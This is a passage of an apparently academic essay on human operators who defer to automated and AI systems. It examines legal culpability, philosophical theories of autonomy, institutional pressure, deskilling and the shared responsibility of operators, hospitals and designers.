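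Coco mostly discusses operators who fail to recognise an error. His analysis can be extended to an operator who notices children's bicycles on the car's roof before he approves the attack:

- If he decides that the drone must know better and sincerely believes that the vehicle is military, he has made an honest mistake and is probably not guilty at the ICC.
- If he thinks that the car may well be civilian but follows the drone anyway, he is reckless. That could have been enough at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but it is probably not enough at the ICC.
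- If he realises that the drone is wrong and uses its error as cover, he attacks civilians intentionally.

The law distinguishes operators by what they knew or foresaw, not by whether they checked or deferred. An operator who never looks at the picture and never suspects a problem is therefore in the same legal position as one who sincerely believes the system. An operator who looks and then defers is in more legal danger than one who doesn't look, but only if some doubt remains.

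A rule that requires knowledge could reward operators for not checking their targets. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar whom Coco discusses, proposes that courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. A wilfully blind operator realises that the target is very probably civilian but deliberately avoids confirming it so he can deny having known. No ICC decision has adopted this reading, and Coco points out that the operator might still lack the *intent* to attack civilians. McFarland's proposal also wouldn't cover operators who trust the machine, since they don't suspect anything.

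*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) uses "accountability gap" for the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible when they have little or no control over an autonomous weapon. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence or strict liability, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. Negligence seems the better basis for operators. It would cover someone who had time to read a list of targets but approved it unread, but given the official findings, it would probably not cover the crew that shot down the Tornado. Strict liability requires no guilty state of mind, so it could punish that crew for a faulty IFF system and for training they didn't design.

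Commanders are harder to hold responsible than this division suggests. A commander can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but Coco doubts this applies if the operators lacked the required state of mind, because they may then have committed no crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, examine systems used in Gaza and propose adapting the rules on command responsibility and on helping others commit crimes. That approach fits cases where commanders set the pace of approvals or left an automatic mode running in unsuitable conditions, though prosecutors would still have to prove what each commander knew.

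## Whether a deferring operator acts autonomously

A radiologist who follows an automated system against her own reading of a scan may be neither negligent nor reckless if the risk to her patient is acceptable. Jovchevski and colleagues think something can still be wrong with what she does, because she may not have acted autonomously.

Autonomy is self-government. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, describe autonomous people as developing their own sense of what is valuable, deciding what matters most to them and acting accordingly. Coercion and deceit undermine autonomy in obvious ways. If an employee works unpaid hours because his boss threatens to fire him, or falsely tells him the company will otherwise collapse, he does what he prefers under the circumstances but does not choose autonomously. The radiologist's case is harder because nobody threatened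 her or lied to her.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and a right against interference. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether the radiologist governed herself in this action; nobody doubts that she has the capacity to do so. Their claim is also local, in Rubel and colleagues' sense, because a person can lack autonomy in one part of her job while running the rest of her life as she pleases.

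### Procedural and substantive autonomy

On a procedural account, whether an action is autonomous depends on how the agent formed the beliefs and desires behind it and how they fit with the rest of her mind, not on what they are about. Harry Frankfurt provided the best-known model, in which people have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes acts on a desire she rejects when she smokes, unlike a smoker who is happy with her habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt was explicitly writing about freedom of the will, and writers on autonomy adopted his account.

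Gerald Dworkin revised his version so that people need not identify with their desires, as long as they can ask whether they do. John Christman holds that autonomy requires competence and authenticity. A competent person can form intentions based on her values and reflect critically on those values. Her values are authentic if sustained reflection would not alienate her from them, meaning she would not find them incompatible with her sense of who she is.

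Substantive accounts also set requirements for the content of a person's beliefs or attitudes. Natalie Stoljar argues that certain kinds of beliefs can make an action non-autonomous, and Catriona Mackenzie argues that lacking certain attitudes towards oneself can do the same. Philosophers often test procedural and substantive accounts on the "deferential wife" from Thomas Hill's 1973 essay on servility, who devotes herself to serving her husband, forms few interests of her own and is content with the arrangement. If she has thought it over and endorses it, she may have to count as autonomous on a procedural account, but she can still count as non-autonomous on a substantive one because she doesn't regard her own wishes as equally important.

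Even philosophers who worry about subordination disagree about whether good social conditions are part of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes feminist doubts about the ideal of the self-sufficient "self-made man", while *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) criticises accounts that include such conditions in the definition of autonomy. Any argument based on a substantive account therefore has a disputed premise.

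### Autonomy in a decision about someone else

The patient with the lung nodule may reasonably not care whether the radiologist acted autonomously in deciding about his care. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the person operating the system, although the operator's sound judgment is not the only thing that matters. The objection is fair, since a patient's survival should come first if it ever conflicted with the radiologist's autonomy.

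The operator's autonomy may still matter because it helps the person her decision affects. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. One part of it is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the field. The other is forming values and preferences about the work that are genuinely one's own.

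AI systems can weaken users' competence because they seldom indicate when they are likely to fail. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see that a patient isn't holding his breath, knows the images will be inaccurate, and pauses the scan. But the word "benign" looks the same whether the software has processed thousands of similar nodules or none. Buijsman and colleagues argue that users lose some of their metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer their own thinking, because they can't tell when to rely on the system and when to question it.

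This seems right, but it applies equally to a radiologist who *overrides* the label without any such signal. Better signals would help both those who defer and those who override, mainly by making their decisions more accurate.

Competence can also decline over years of use. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that the more they relied on decision support, the less they knew about their customers' data and how to do their tasks unaided. These self-reports are weaker evidence of lost skill than test results would be.

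Values can shift too, without people noticing. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. They were more likely than a control group to take that side, both in their posts and when the researchers later asked for their opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't.

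Similarly, if a program labels every nodule with less than a 5% chance of cancer "benign", a radiologist who works with it for years may come to regard 5% as an acceptable risk without ever having considered the matter. The closest evidence that Buijsman and colleagues give is an experiment by Vicente and Matute on classifying medical images. Participants who had worked with a biased AI continued to make more errors in line with its bias on a second task, which they did without the AI. This suggests a lasting habit of making mistakes rather than a change in values.

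Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing autonomy in a skill isn't always bad. A programmer who can no longer write much code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with an assistant. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious. But a radiologist whose patients do better when she follows the system could also say that she has lost nothing important.

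The radiologist might still have a complaint of her own. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control* raises the concern that clinicians may become less able to live up to their professional standards and identity. A radiologist whose readings never affect anything has a worse job, even if her patients are safe. Jovchevski and colleagues call such concerns "ethical", because they are about how to live, and use "moral" for what people owe each other. Their arguments about autonomy are ethical in this sense, so even if those arguments succeed, they don't show that the radiologist has wronged her patient.

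### Acting against one's own belief

One of the arguments is that the radiologist's action is inconsistent with what she believes:

1. An action is autonomous only if manifestly inconsistent beliefs do not guide it. Christman defines these as beliefs that the agent could easily bring to mind and recognise as incompatible.
2. The radiologist believes that the nodule is probably not benign, which implies that she should not discharge the patient.
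3. She discharges him anyway, because she believes that the system is a better authority than she is.
4. So her action conflicts with a belief she holds, and is not autonomous.

But her beliefs may be consistent. "This nodule is suspicious on my evidence" and "this nodule is benign, all things considered" can both be true, because they rest on different evidence. In the earlier worked example, the chance of cancer is 85% on the radiologist's reading alone and 23% once she takes the "benign" label into account. She revises her judgment in light of added evidence, much as anyone might after a second opinion.

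Another problem with the argument is that her belief about the nodule does not determine what she believes she should do. A doctor can think that a nodule is probably benign and still order a follow-up because of the stakes. Self-government depends on whether her action fits her conclusion about what to do. The clerk who applies a risk score he disbelieves may therefore be governing himself, if he thinks his job requires him to apply it.

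Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, discusses an air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that her computer reports as clear. She believes that the runway is not clear, but she may still *accept* that it is, because the computer is generally far more reliable than she is. Rooksby takes this distinction between belief and acceptance from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, for whom believing something means feeling that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise in reasoning.

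If Cohen is right, a person can knowingly act on a premise she doesn't believe, and the decision to do so is her own. The pilot in cloud also does this when he trusts his altimeter over his own senses. A decision can be autonomous even if it is bad. The controller's decision looks bad, since sending a plane round again takes a few minutes and a collision could kill hundreds of people.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't cover every case. An operator who is undecided, or not very confident, may trust the system more than herself, and then her own deliberation recommends following it. The exception seems to extend to operators who are fairly confident. A radiologist who is 85% sure of her reading can still think that a system with 95% accuracy is more likely to be right.

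This leaves the operator who has considered the system's record, still thinks it is wrong about this patient and that she should order a follow-up, and discharges him anyway. She acts against her own judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will. But it is hard to see how too much trust in the system could explain this, because if she trusted it that much, its label would have changed her conclusion. She probably had some other motive, such as wanting to avoid a dispute or get home. The argument therefore works best against people who aren't really deferring.

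It is also unclear how many such people there are. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, players gave their assessment before they received the AI's advice, so those who then acted against their assessment may have changed their minds. The dermatologists who gave up a correct diagnosis revised their *answer*, which suggests that most of them had changed their minds too.

Saying that deferring operators don't act autonomously could also excuse them. Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 1998 that some people who work with expert systems are "epistemically enslaved". They depend on information they can't assess, from a system they can't inspect, and have very little time to decide. He concluded that they are not morally responsible for the resulting disasters. Rooksby replies that people depend on experts in this way all the time, as when they trust a mechanic, and that dependence doesn't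 force anyone to believe what a computer reports. An operator can therefore argue that deferring was rational, but not that she had no choice.

If the radiologist's decision wasn't autonomous, she could try to use van den Hoven's excuse. That would be a problem for Jovchevski and colleagues, who also hold that she owes her patient a justification. They could answer that people who act from weakness of will are still responsible for what they do. This is true, but it means that lacking autonomy in this sense is less serious than it sounds.

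### Trust that never changes

For operators who are unsure of their own judgment, Jovchevski and colleagues have a different argument. They begin with Dworkin's claim that autonomous people can examine their motives and change them. Nobody can change a belief just by wanting to, so for beliefs they require an ability to revise them where appropriate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person holds a belief autonomously only if she has, and adequately uses, the ability to revise it in response to evidence.
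2. An operator's trust in a system rests on her beliefs about how often its cues are right.
3. So evidence that its cues are wrong should reduce her trust.
4. If her trust stays the same while such evidence accumulates, she is not adequately using her ability to revise her beliefs.
5. So her trust is not autonomous, and neither are the decisions that rest on it.

They concede that a single mistake may change nothing, because even a very reliable system sometimes makes one. But they claim that beyond "a certain threshold", which they don't specify, continued deference suggests something is wrong with the operator's capacity to revise her beliefs.

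It can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the radiologist believes that the system is right 95% of the time. Five errors in 100 cases are what she should expect, so they give her no reason to trust it less. Suppose also that the only alternative she considers is that the system is right 80% of the time, and that she starts out thinking the higher figure nine times as likely. After 100 cases with *k* errors, the odds in favour of the lower figure are

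(1/9) × (0.20/0.05)^k × (0.80/0.95)^(100 − k).

Each error multiplies the odds in favor of the lower figure by four, and each correct label reduces them by about 16%. After 12 errors, the higher figure is still about twice as likely as the lower one, but after 13 the lower figure is more than twice as likely. So there is a threshold, but it depends on how confident she was to begin with and which alternatives she takes seriously. If she had started out thinking the two figures equally likely, 11 errors would have left her undecided.

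An operator may be right to keep deferring to a system even when she should trust it less. If she concludes that it is right 90% of the time rather than 95%, her trust should fall, but she still has reason to defer if it is still more accurate than she is. Her behavior would not change, so continued deference is poor evidence that her trust doesn't respond to the system's errors. Asking her what record of errors would make her stop deferring would be more informative.

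She also has to find out about the system's errors, and disagreeing with it does not show her that it erred. In the worked example, she and the system will disagree in 18.5% of cases even if it performs exactly as she expects, and she will be wrong in most of those cases. If the hospital never tells her what happened to the patients she discharged, her trust may stay the same because she receives no evidence against it. That would be the hospital's fault and would not show that she is unable to revise her beliefs.

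A few errors can be enough if they have something in common. Suppose she learns the outcomes for three malignant nodules with spiky edges, and the system had labelled all three benign. If the system labels 95% of such nodules correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance of it getting all three wrong is 1 in 8,000. If it labels only 70% correctly, the chance is about 1 in 37. As long as she didn't pick these three out of a longer list, they are strong evidence that the system is bad at this kind of nodule, however good its overall record is. If she keeps trusting its labels on spiky nodules as much as before, she is ignoring that evidence.

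Dzindolet's participants may have done something like this when an explanation of the aid's errors made them trust it more. So unresponsive trust is probably a real problem, but it is less clear whether it is a failure of autonomy. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* observes that, on standard contemporary accounts, false beliefs and irrational attitudes don't by themselves stop people from being autonomous. It rejects those accounts and argues that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons.

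Jovchevski and colleagues try to avoid taking sides by saying that a capacity to revise beliefs already involves some sensitivity to evidence. But people can have this capacity without using it on a particular subject. A football fan who insists every season that a hopeless manager is about to succeed may have no trouble revising his other beliefs. Few people would say that his stubbornness about the manager means he doesn't govern himself.

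The argument also applies to people who never defer. If a radiologist overrides the system every time, no matter how good its record becomes, her trust in it isn't responding to evidence either. If not responding to evidence removes autonomy, she has lost as much of it as a colleague who always follows the system.

### Not feeling entitled to decide

The substantive argument is about the operator's attitude towards herself:

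1. An action is autonomous only if the agent regards herself as a legitimate authority on the decision.
2. An operator who follows a cue after attending to evidence against it does not regard herself in this way.
3. So her action is not autonomous.

Jovchevski and colleagues think the operator is only partly to blame for this, because workplaces can wear down people's trust in their own judgment and many people see computers as more objective than humans. They cite a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues in which 84 students considered the same reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system than when they thought it came from a human adviser. The students had no good reason for this preference.

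Some operators have a good reason to defer. A radiologist might follow a system because she has compared its record on lung nodules with her own and found that the system is better. If the argument were sound, she could become autonomous by overestimating her own ability, and an arrogant colleague with a worse record would already meet the requirement for autonomy.

But "legitimate authority" can mean either the person best placed to get the answer right or the person entitled to make the decision. A judge who accepts a laboratory's finding about a DNA sample thinks the laboratory knows more about DNA than she does, but she has no doubt that the verdict is hers to give. The modest radiologist can take the same view of the system. Autonomy plausibly requires people to think they are entitled to make their own decisions, but not to think they are more accurate than everyone else. Deferring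 to a system shows only that the operator thinks the system is more accurate.

Some operators may feel that they have no business questioning a computer. *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (Westlund, 2001) offers a way to tell them apart from modest ones. Westlund holds that autonomy depends on being disposed to hold oneself answerable to others, and that extreme, self-abnegating deference undermines this. *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (Jackson, 2018) explains that Westlund connects answerability with the ability to reflect critically and to discuss one's reasons with others.

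Suppose someone asks why the patient with the spiky nodule went home. The modest radiologist can describe how well the system does on such nodules, what information it had and what would have made her override it. Her answer shows that she is still governing herself, although the patient might want an answer about his own scan instead. A servile colleague who signed the same discharge fails Westlund's test, because she can reply only that it isn't her place to question the software's output.

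### Transferring authority and abdicating it

People often govern themselves by choosing whom to follow. Raz's account of authority allows for this, since a radiologist who wants to find cancers and follows a system because it finds more of them is pursuing her own aim. But he excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

Zagzebski similarly holds that preemption in belief is compatible with intellectual self-government because it rests on a person's own conscientious judgment about whom to trust.

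Some tasks do fall under Raz's exception. Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), gives the examples of choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword, which it would be inappropriate to hand over even to a more reliable computer. Reading a scan is different because its purpose is to find out whether the patient has cancer, and he gains nothing from the radiologist working it out herself. Deciding how much risk to accept is closer to the exception, but the patient has the most reason to want to make that decision himself.

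Kuflik distinguishes a rational transfer of authority from an irresponsible abdication of autonomy. In his view, autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether a person's or a computer's, as long as they keep what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is functioning as authorised, and to withdraw its authority if necessary.

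By this standard, nobody can tell from a single discharge whether the radiologist has abdicated. She could follow the system on every nodule for a year and remain autonomous, provided she occasionally checks whether its labels were right and would stop relying on it if they proved unreliable. A colleague has abdicated if she would keep following the system whatever she learned about it, even if she has followed it only twice.

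The standard is harder to meet in a hospital than in private life. The radiologist probably didn't choose the system, and she can't have it switched off. She can stop relying on it in her own decisions and report its errors, which seems enough for her self-government. The hospital has to do the rest of the reviewing because one person sees too few cases.

Long deference may also damage the skills that oversight requires. Kuflik warns that people magnify their own fallibility when they rely on computers so much that they lose touch with the human experience behind the programs. A radiologist who hasn't formed her own view of a scan in five years might still be willing to withdraw her trust but unable to tell when she should. Elijah Millgram doubts more generally that people can choose whom to trust, because they need to be experts already to recognise other experts. Automated systems partly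 avoid this problem, because someone who can't read a scan can still count how many of the nodules that a program labelled benign later proved malignant. But that person would find it much harder to recognise an unusual case before the outcome was known.

Another objection is that a person can freely choose an arrangement that leaves her less free, as recruits do when they join an army. Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, argues that some practical deference undermines autonomy in this way because it places the deferring person in a social relation in which another person rules her, not because she fails to express her authentic self or to follow good reasons. On this view, someone could have consistent beliefs and well-founded trust and still lack autonomy.

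A program probably cannot rule anyone in this sense. Its designers might rule the radiologist if she always acts on the label "benign", because she then always applies the level of risk they chose. But Garnett describes the loss as a partial disconnection from the good of "a self-authored life", and deferring about lung nodules affects only a small part of a radiologist's life. The loss would be greater if she deferred about most of her work.

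The original description of the radiologist's case does not show that she failed to govern herself. She did fail if she still thought, when she signed, that discharging the patient was the wrong thing to do. There is also good reason to think she failed if she believed it wasn't her place to question the software, or if no record of errors would have changed her trust in it, though some theories of autonomy imply otherwise. If none of this is true, she acted autonomously, even if she made a serious mistake about the nodule.

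## Operators who are pressed or forced to defer

An operator can follow an automated system without trusting it more than herself. A doctor who thinks a risk score is wrong may still act on it because she could lose her licence for overriding it. Weggemans (2025), in *Computer says no*, argues that trust explains only part of people's compliance with computers, since some comply even when they believe the output is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues find deference that comes from institutional pressure morally concerning but don't count it as automation bias.

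Weggemans describes a cyclist who followed his navigation app into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam. He had noticed the red signs and remembered thinking that he wasn't allowed in, but the app showed a cycle lane. He blamed the app, and a police officer pointed out that he also had a brain. This is a weak example of compliance without trust, because he seems to have believed the app and nothing stopped him from turning round.

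Other operators have less choice about whether to defer. They may face punishment for disagreeing, have lost the skill to recognise an error, or have no way to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts hold people responsible only if they had some control over the outcome, could consider the consequences and were free to choose. Punishment mainly affects operators' freedom, while lacking the skill or means to check mainly affects what they can know.

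### When disagreement is costly

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, reported by Gravett in 2023, about programs such as COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Many respondents did not consider these tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. The survey recorded attitudes, so it doesn't show how often a judge made a decision she thought wrong because of a score.

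A judge can have a reason to follow a program's risk label that has nothing to do with whether the label is right. Suppose a program labels 100 defendants high-risk, and the judge correctly believes that only 20 of them would reoffend if released. If she detains all 100, nobody will ever identify the 80 she detained needlessly. If she releases all 100, 20 will reoffend, and each of their files will contain a warning that she overrode. Releasing them might still be a mistake, since 20 crimes would do serious harm.

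Doctors who prescribe opioids in the United States can face a more direct threat. *Dosing Discrimination* describes how software companies use proprietary algorithms to score each patient's risk of drug misuse from states' prescription records. The dominant program is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health. A news article in the AI Incident Database quotes the manufacturer as saying the scores "are intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making".

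Giorgia Pozzi argued in 2023 that doctors are nevertheless under pressure to comply. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise her account, a doctor who prescribes against NarxCare's recommendation risks being flagged as an "overprescriber", which could damage her reputation and even lead to the loss of her licence. Her caution may harm the patient. The news article quotes a surgeon who operates on the nose and face and finds it difficult to avoid opioids because the procedures are so painful. Pozzi's account doesn't measure how many doctors give in to the pressure, and some clinicians refuse to treat the scores as decisive or find ways to work around them.

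Some pressure on prescribers is reasonable, because careless opioid prescribing kills people. Penalising harmful prescribing gives doctors a reason to be careful, but if a rule penalises them for departing from a score, they have a reason to follow it even when they have been careful and disagree.

Doctors may also fear being sued. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the system had advised standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable if she had accepted the advice. When it had advised non-standard care, rejecting it gave her no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer if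 an AI system had found it than if the system had also missed it. Real jurors hear evidence and deliberate, so these results are only a rough guide to what courts would do.

On this evidence, the radiologist with the spiky nodule has little reason to fear overriding the label. Follow-up is the ordinary response to such a nodule, and few patients sue over an extra scan. She would have more to fear if the system had labelled the nodule suspicious and she had sent the patient home. Fear of liability therefore pushes her towards the cautious option, whether or not the system advises it.

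An operator who complies under threat is still choosing, and how far the threat excuses her depends on how serious it is compared with the harm to the person affected. A doctor who could lose her licence has a partial excuse for giving a patient a weaker painkiller for a day, but a much poorer one for leaving him in severe pain for weeks. A judge who merely wants to avoid criticism has almost no excuse for detaining someone she thinks should go free. She is arguably more at fault than a radiologist who trusts a system too much, because the radiologist believes she is helping her patient. Operators can often record their disagreement or ask a colleague to review the case without openly defying anyone, and their excuse is weaker if they don't.

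An employer or regulator that punishes disagreement is responsible for the pressure and shares responsibility for the bad decisions that result. The designer is responsible for the score's accuracy and for describing its limits honestly. If the designer also builds a feature that reports operators for overriding the score, it shares responsibility for the pressure.

### When the skill to disagree has faded

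Even a doctor under no threat may be unable to disagree with an automated system, because she no longer reads scans well enough to see that its label is wrong. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper, summarises the usual explanation, which is that clinicians who hand tasks to automated systems practise less and move from doing the work to supervising it, so their perceptual and interpretive skills weaken. Trainees get fewer chances to repeat a task, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they have learned.

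Direct evidence is scarce, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies one study that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had worked routinely with AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies that endoscopists in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that flags possible adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

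Chance would seldom produce a gap this large in samples of this size. But the study compared different patients at different times, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. By the standards of *Augmentation or erosion?*, a single before-and-after comparison is only a signal that needs further testing. It also can't show how long such a loss would last or whether practice would reverse it.

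Even a real loss of six percentage points might be worth accepting. In two randomised trials, systems of this kind raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose the system adds about nine points, the smaller of these gains, and doctors who are used to it do six points worse whenever it is unavailable. More patients would still have their adenomas found overall if the system were used in more than about 40% of colonoscopies. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different hospitals. It also assumes that doctors who lose unaided skill don't find less when the system is running.

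The Polish study measured how well doctors find adenomas, which isn't quite the same as recognising a system's errors. Doctors need that skill to notice an adenoma the system has missed, so the result is relevant to errors of omission. It is less relevant to errors of commission, such as removing harmless tissue because the system flagged it, since the study didn't test whether the doctors had become worse at rejecting false alarms.

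*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, another recent paper, is more optimistic and emphasises that current medical AI mostly assists doctors, for example with documentation, billing and scheduling. Part of the disagreement is about which tasks doctors hand over, because a radiologist who uses software for billing won't get worse at reading scans. But the paper also acknowledges the concern that over-reliance may particularly harm doctors early in their careers, who may never acquire essential skills. A trainee who has always seen the AI's label beside the scan might not find out that she can't read scans alone until a label is wrong, whereas a specialist who has lost that skill may at least remember having it.

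A doctor's skills fade gradually, so the loss can rarely be blamed on a single decision she made. It is also hard for her to notice the decline, because she needs the fading skill to recognise her own mistakes. The hospital is mostly responsible for keeping its doctors competent, since it can compare their unaided results over several years and decides how often they work without the system. The system's designer should warn hospitals if its own studies show a loss of skill.

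Switching the system off to keep doctors in practice also harms some patients. If the system adds nine percentage points to detection, then about nine of every 100 patients examined without it will have adenomas that the doctor misses but would have found with it. Practising on recordings would avoid that harm, though it may train doctors less well. If a test shows that a doctor can no longer recognise the system's errors, she becomes responsible for continuing to sign as if she could.

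### When there is no means of checking

Some operators are skilled and free to disagree but can't check the output in the time they have. Van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, warns that computers may extend people's abilities until "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". People in that position can do more than before but can no longer work out for themselves what is right or explain their actions to others.

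His 1998 argument about "epistemically enslaved" operators relies on two notions, which Rooksby sets out in detail. Someone is epistemically dependent on an expert if she has good reason to believe what the expert claims but can't assess it herself. John Hardwig, who described this kind of dependence, gave the example of his own reliance on physicists about relativity. An epistemic niche is a work environment that meets four conditions:

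- Nobody can monitor or keep track of everything the computers are doing.
- The operator has to decide, has very little time and can't get outside help.
- The computers may contain errors, such as programming bugs or a flawed model of the world.
- As a result, she can't question the system in the way people question human experts to find out whether they are reliable.

An operator is epistemically enslaved if she depends on a system in this way and works in a niche of which it is part. The argument that she isn't responsible then runs as follows:

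1. An enslaved operator doesn't know the grounds for what she accepts from the system.
2. So she lacks intellectual autonomy.
3. Without intellectual autonomy, she can't decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others.
4. She can be morally responsible only if she can do these things.
5. So she isn't morally responsible for a disaster that results from the system's error.

Rooksby objects that people depend on experts in this way all the time. If so, only the pressure to decide quickly distinguishes the enslaved operator from anyone else, and people often face such pressure without a computer. Van den Hoven could reply that pressure is the important condition, since a driver can usually get a second opinion about her brakes. But then the lack of time excuses the operator, and it would excuse her equally if a colleague had given her the wrong information by telephone.

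Rooksby's other objection is that enslavement doesn't take away as much autonomy as van den Hoven thinks. Her air traffic controller could doubt the computer's report, and even an operator who believes such a report may still have to decide what to do about it. French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car after a computer wrongly identified it as stolen. They may have had no way to check the record, but the computer didn't recommend shooting anyone, and Rooksby assumes that they had less deadly options. She applies a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo, under which ignorance excuses an act only if the person couldn't have avoided the act given her ignorance, and couldn't reasonably have avoided the ignorance. The officers fail the first part because, on Rooksby's assumption, they could have avoided killing the driver even while believing the car was stolen.

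This objection is the more convincing because it explains why an operator can be responsible for an action even when she isn't responsible for the false belief behind it. It also applies to the radiologist, who can order a follow-up even if she can't test the label. It doesn't apply to operators who have only one reasonable course of action, such as those who take direct orders from a system, and Rooksby accepts that some of them may not be responsible.

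People can also wrongly believe they have no grounds to object. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, two American warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their captains didn't dispute the Vincennes' identification because they thought its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked. They couldn't check what the crew had seen, but their own identification gave them good reason to challenge the Vincennes'.

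### An obligation to comply

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* that a doctor in a life-critical setting may be morally obliged to comply with a system's output if she can't assess it on the spot, because she couldn't justify the moral risk of refusing at that moment. They call this harmful epistemic dependence.

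Suppose a system warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends immediate antibiotics. If the doctor waits and the patient dies, she will find it hard to explain why she ignored the warning. She plausibly has an obligation to comply, because the treatment is usually much less dangerous than the delay. But if the system reports that the patient is fine and she suspects sepsis, the danger of waiting may justify treating him anyway, so being unable to check an output doesn't by itself oblige her to follow it.

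The obligation also depends on how good the system is. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a sepsis model, already in clinical use, that scored only 0.63 in an independent evaluation. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model gives the higher risk score to the one with sepsis only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A doctor at the bedside can't discover this, but a hospital can test a system on its own past patients before relying on it. If the hospital skips the test, it is responsible for putting the doctor in a position where following a poor system seems like her duty. Pozzi and colleagues also look for the remedy in the design of the work environment.

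Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, were in an even worse position in the 1980s. Cummings explains that a technician could enter the wrong data, correct it so that the display looked accurate, and then unknowingly give the patient a lethal dose. The only sign of trouble was an obscure error message, "Malfunction 54". The machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

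A technician who sees the correct settings on the screen and starts the treatment has done nothing wrong. Ignoring an error message is closer to a fault, but the machine's designers had made that natural. The encyclopedia lists other causes, including software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor investigation of accident reports. It treats the case as a classic example of the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to determine who was responsible for what. People were still responsible, and those who could test the software and investigate the reports had far more power to prevent the deaths than the technicians did.

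### Who must make checking possible

Van den Hoven holds that users can't simply plead enslavement, because they also have "meta-task responsibilities". On his view, anyone with a task must make sure that conditions allow her to do it without causing harm. An operator who can't check a system's output therefore has at most a partial excuse, because she should have made sure that she could.

Rooksby thinks this asks too much of individuals. She distinguishes an operator's responsibility for her own abilities from responsibility for the conditions around her. Her example is a man who takes a bus to the butcher every Saturday. He should keep his Saturdays free and find out which bus to take, but it seems far-fetched to make him responsible for everything else the trip depends on, at least beyond taking reasonable steps. Rooksby argues that in an organisation, the group as a whole is responsible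 for the conditions around the operator, and can assign that responsibility to supervisors or commission an independent review.

One of her reasons is that ordinary employees can't find most software errors, when even the designers can't guarantee there are none. Another is that information systems mix computed results with information people have entered, and the user often can't tell them apart. A junior employee who had to vouch for all of it would have to check whether her own superiors had entered something false.

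This seems right about individuals, but Rooksby concedes that it may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. A hospital can avoid that by making someone responsible in advance for testing the system and investigating reported errors. Rooksby also says her account of shared responsibility is most plausible for a group of equals who decide together how to divide their work. Radiologists and hospital managers usually aren't equals, which is a reason to make the managers responsible for the conditions they control, such as workload and staffing.

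Under this division, the radiologist is responsible for learning how to use the system, knowing its published limits and reporting errors she notices. The hospital must test the system and give her enough time to check its labels. The designer must disclose what information the system uses and which kinds of case it was not tested on. Rooksby recommends extra time for supervisory tasks, better training, and channels for reporting problems, such as internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres.

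*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that organisations, like individuals, may favour a system's output over contradictory information. If a hospital's managers trust a system so much that they halve the time radiologists have to read each scan, a radiologist can't make up for the lost time by being more careful.

### The moral buffer and the crumple zone

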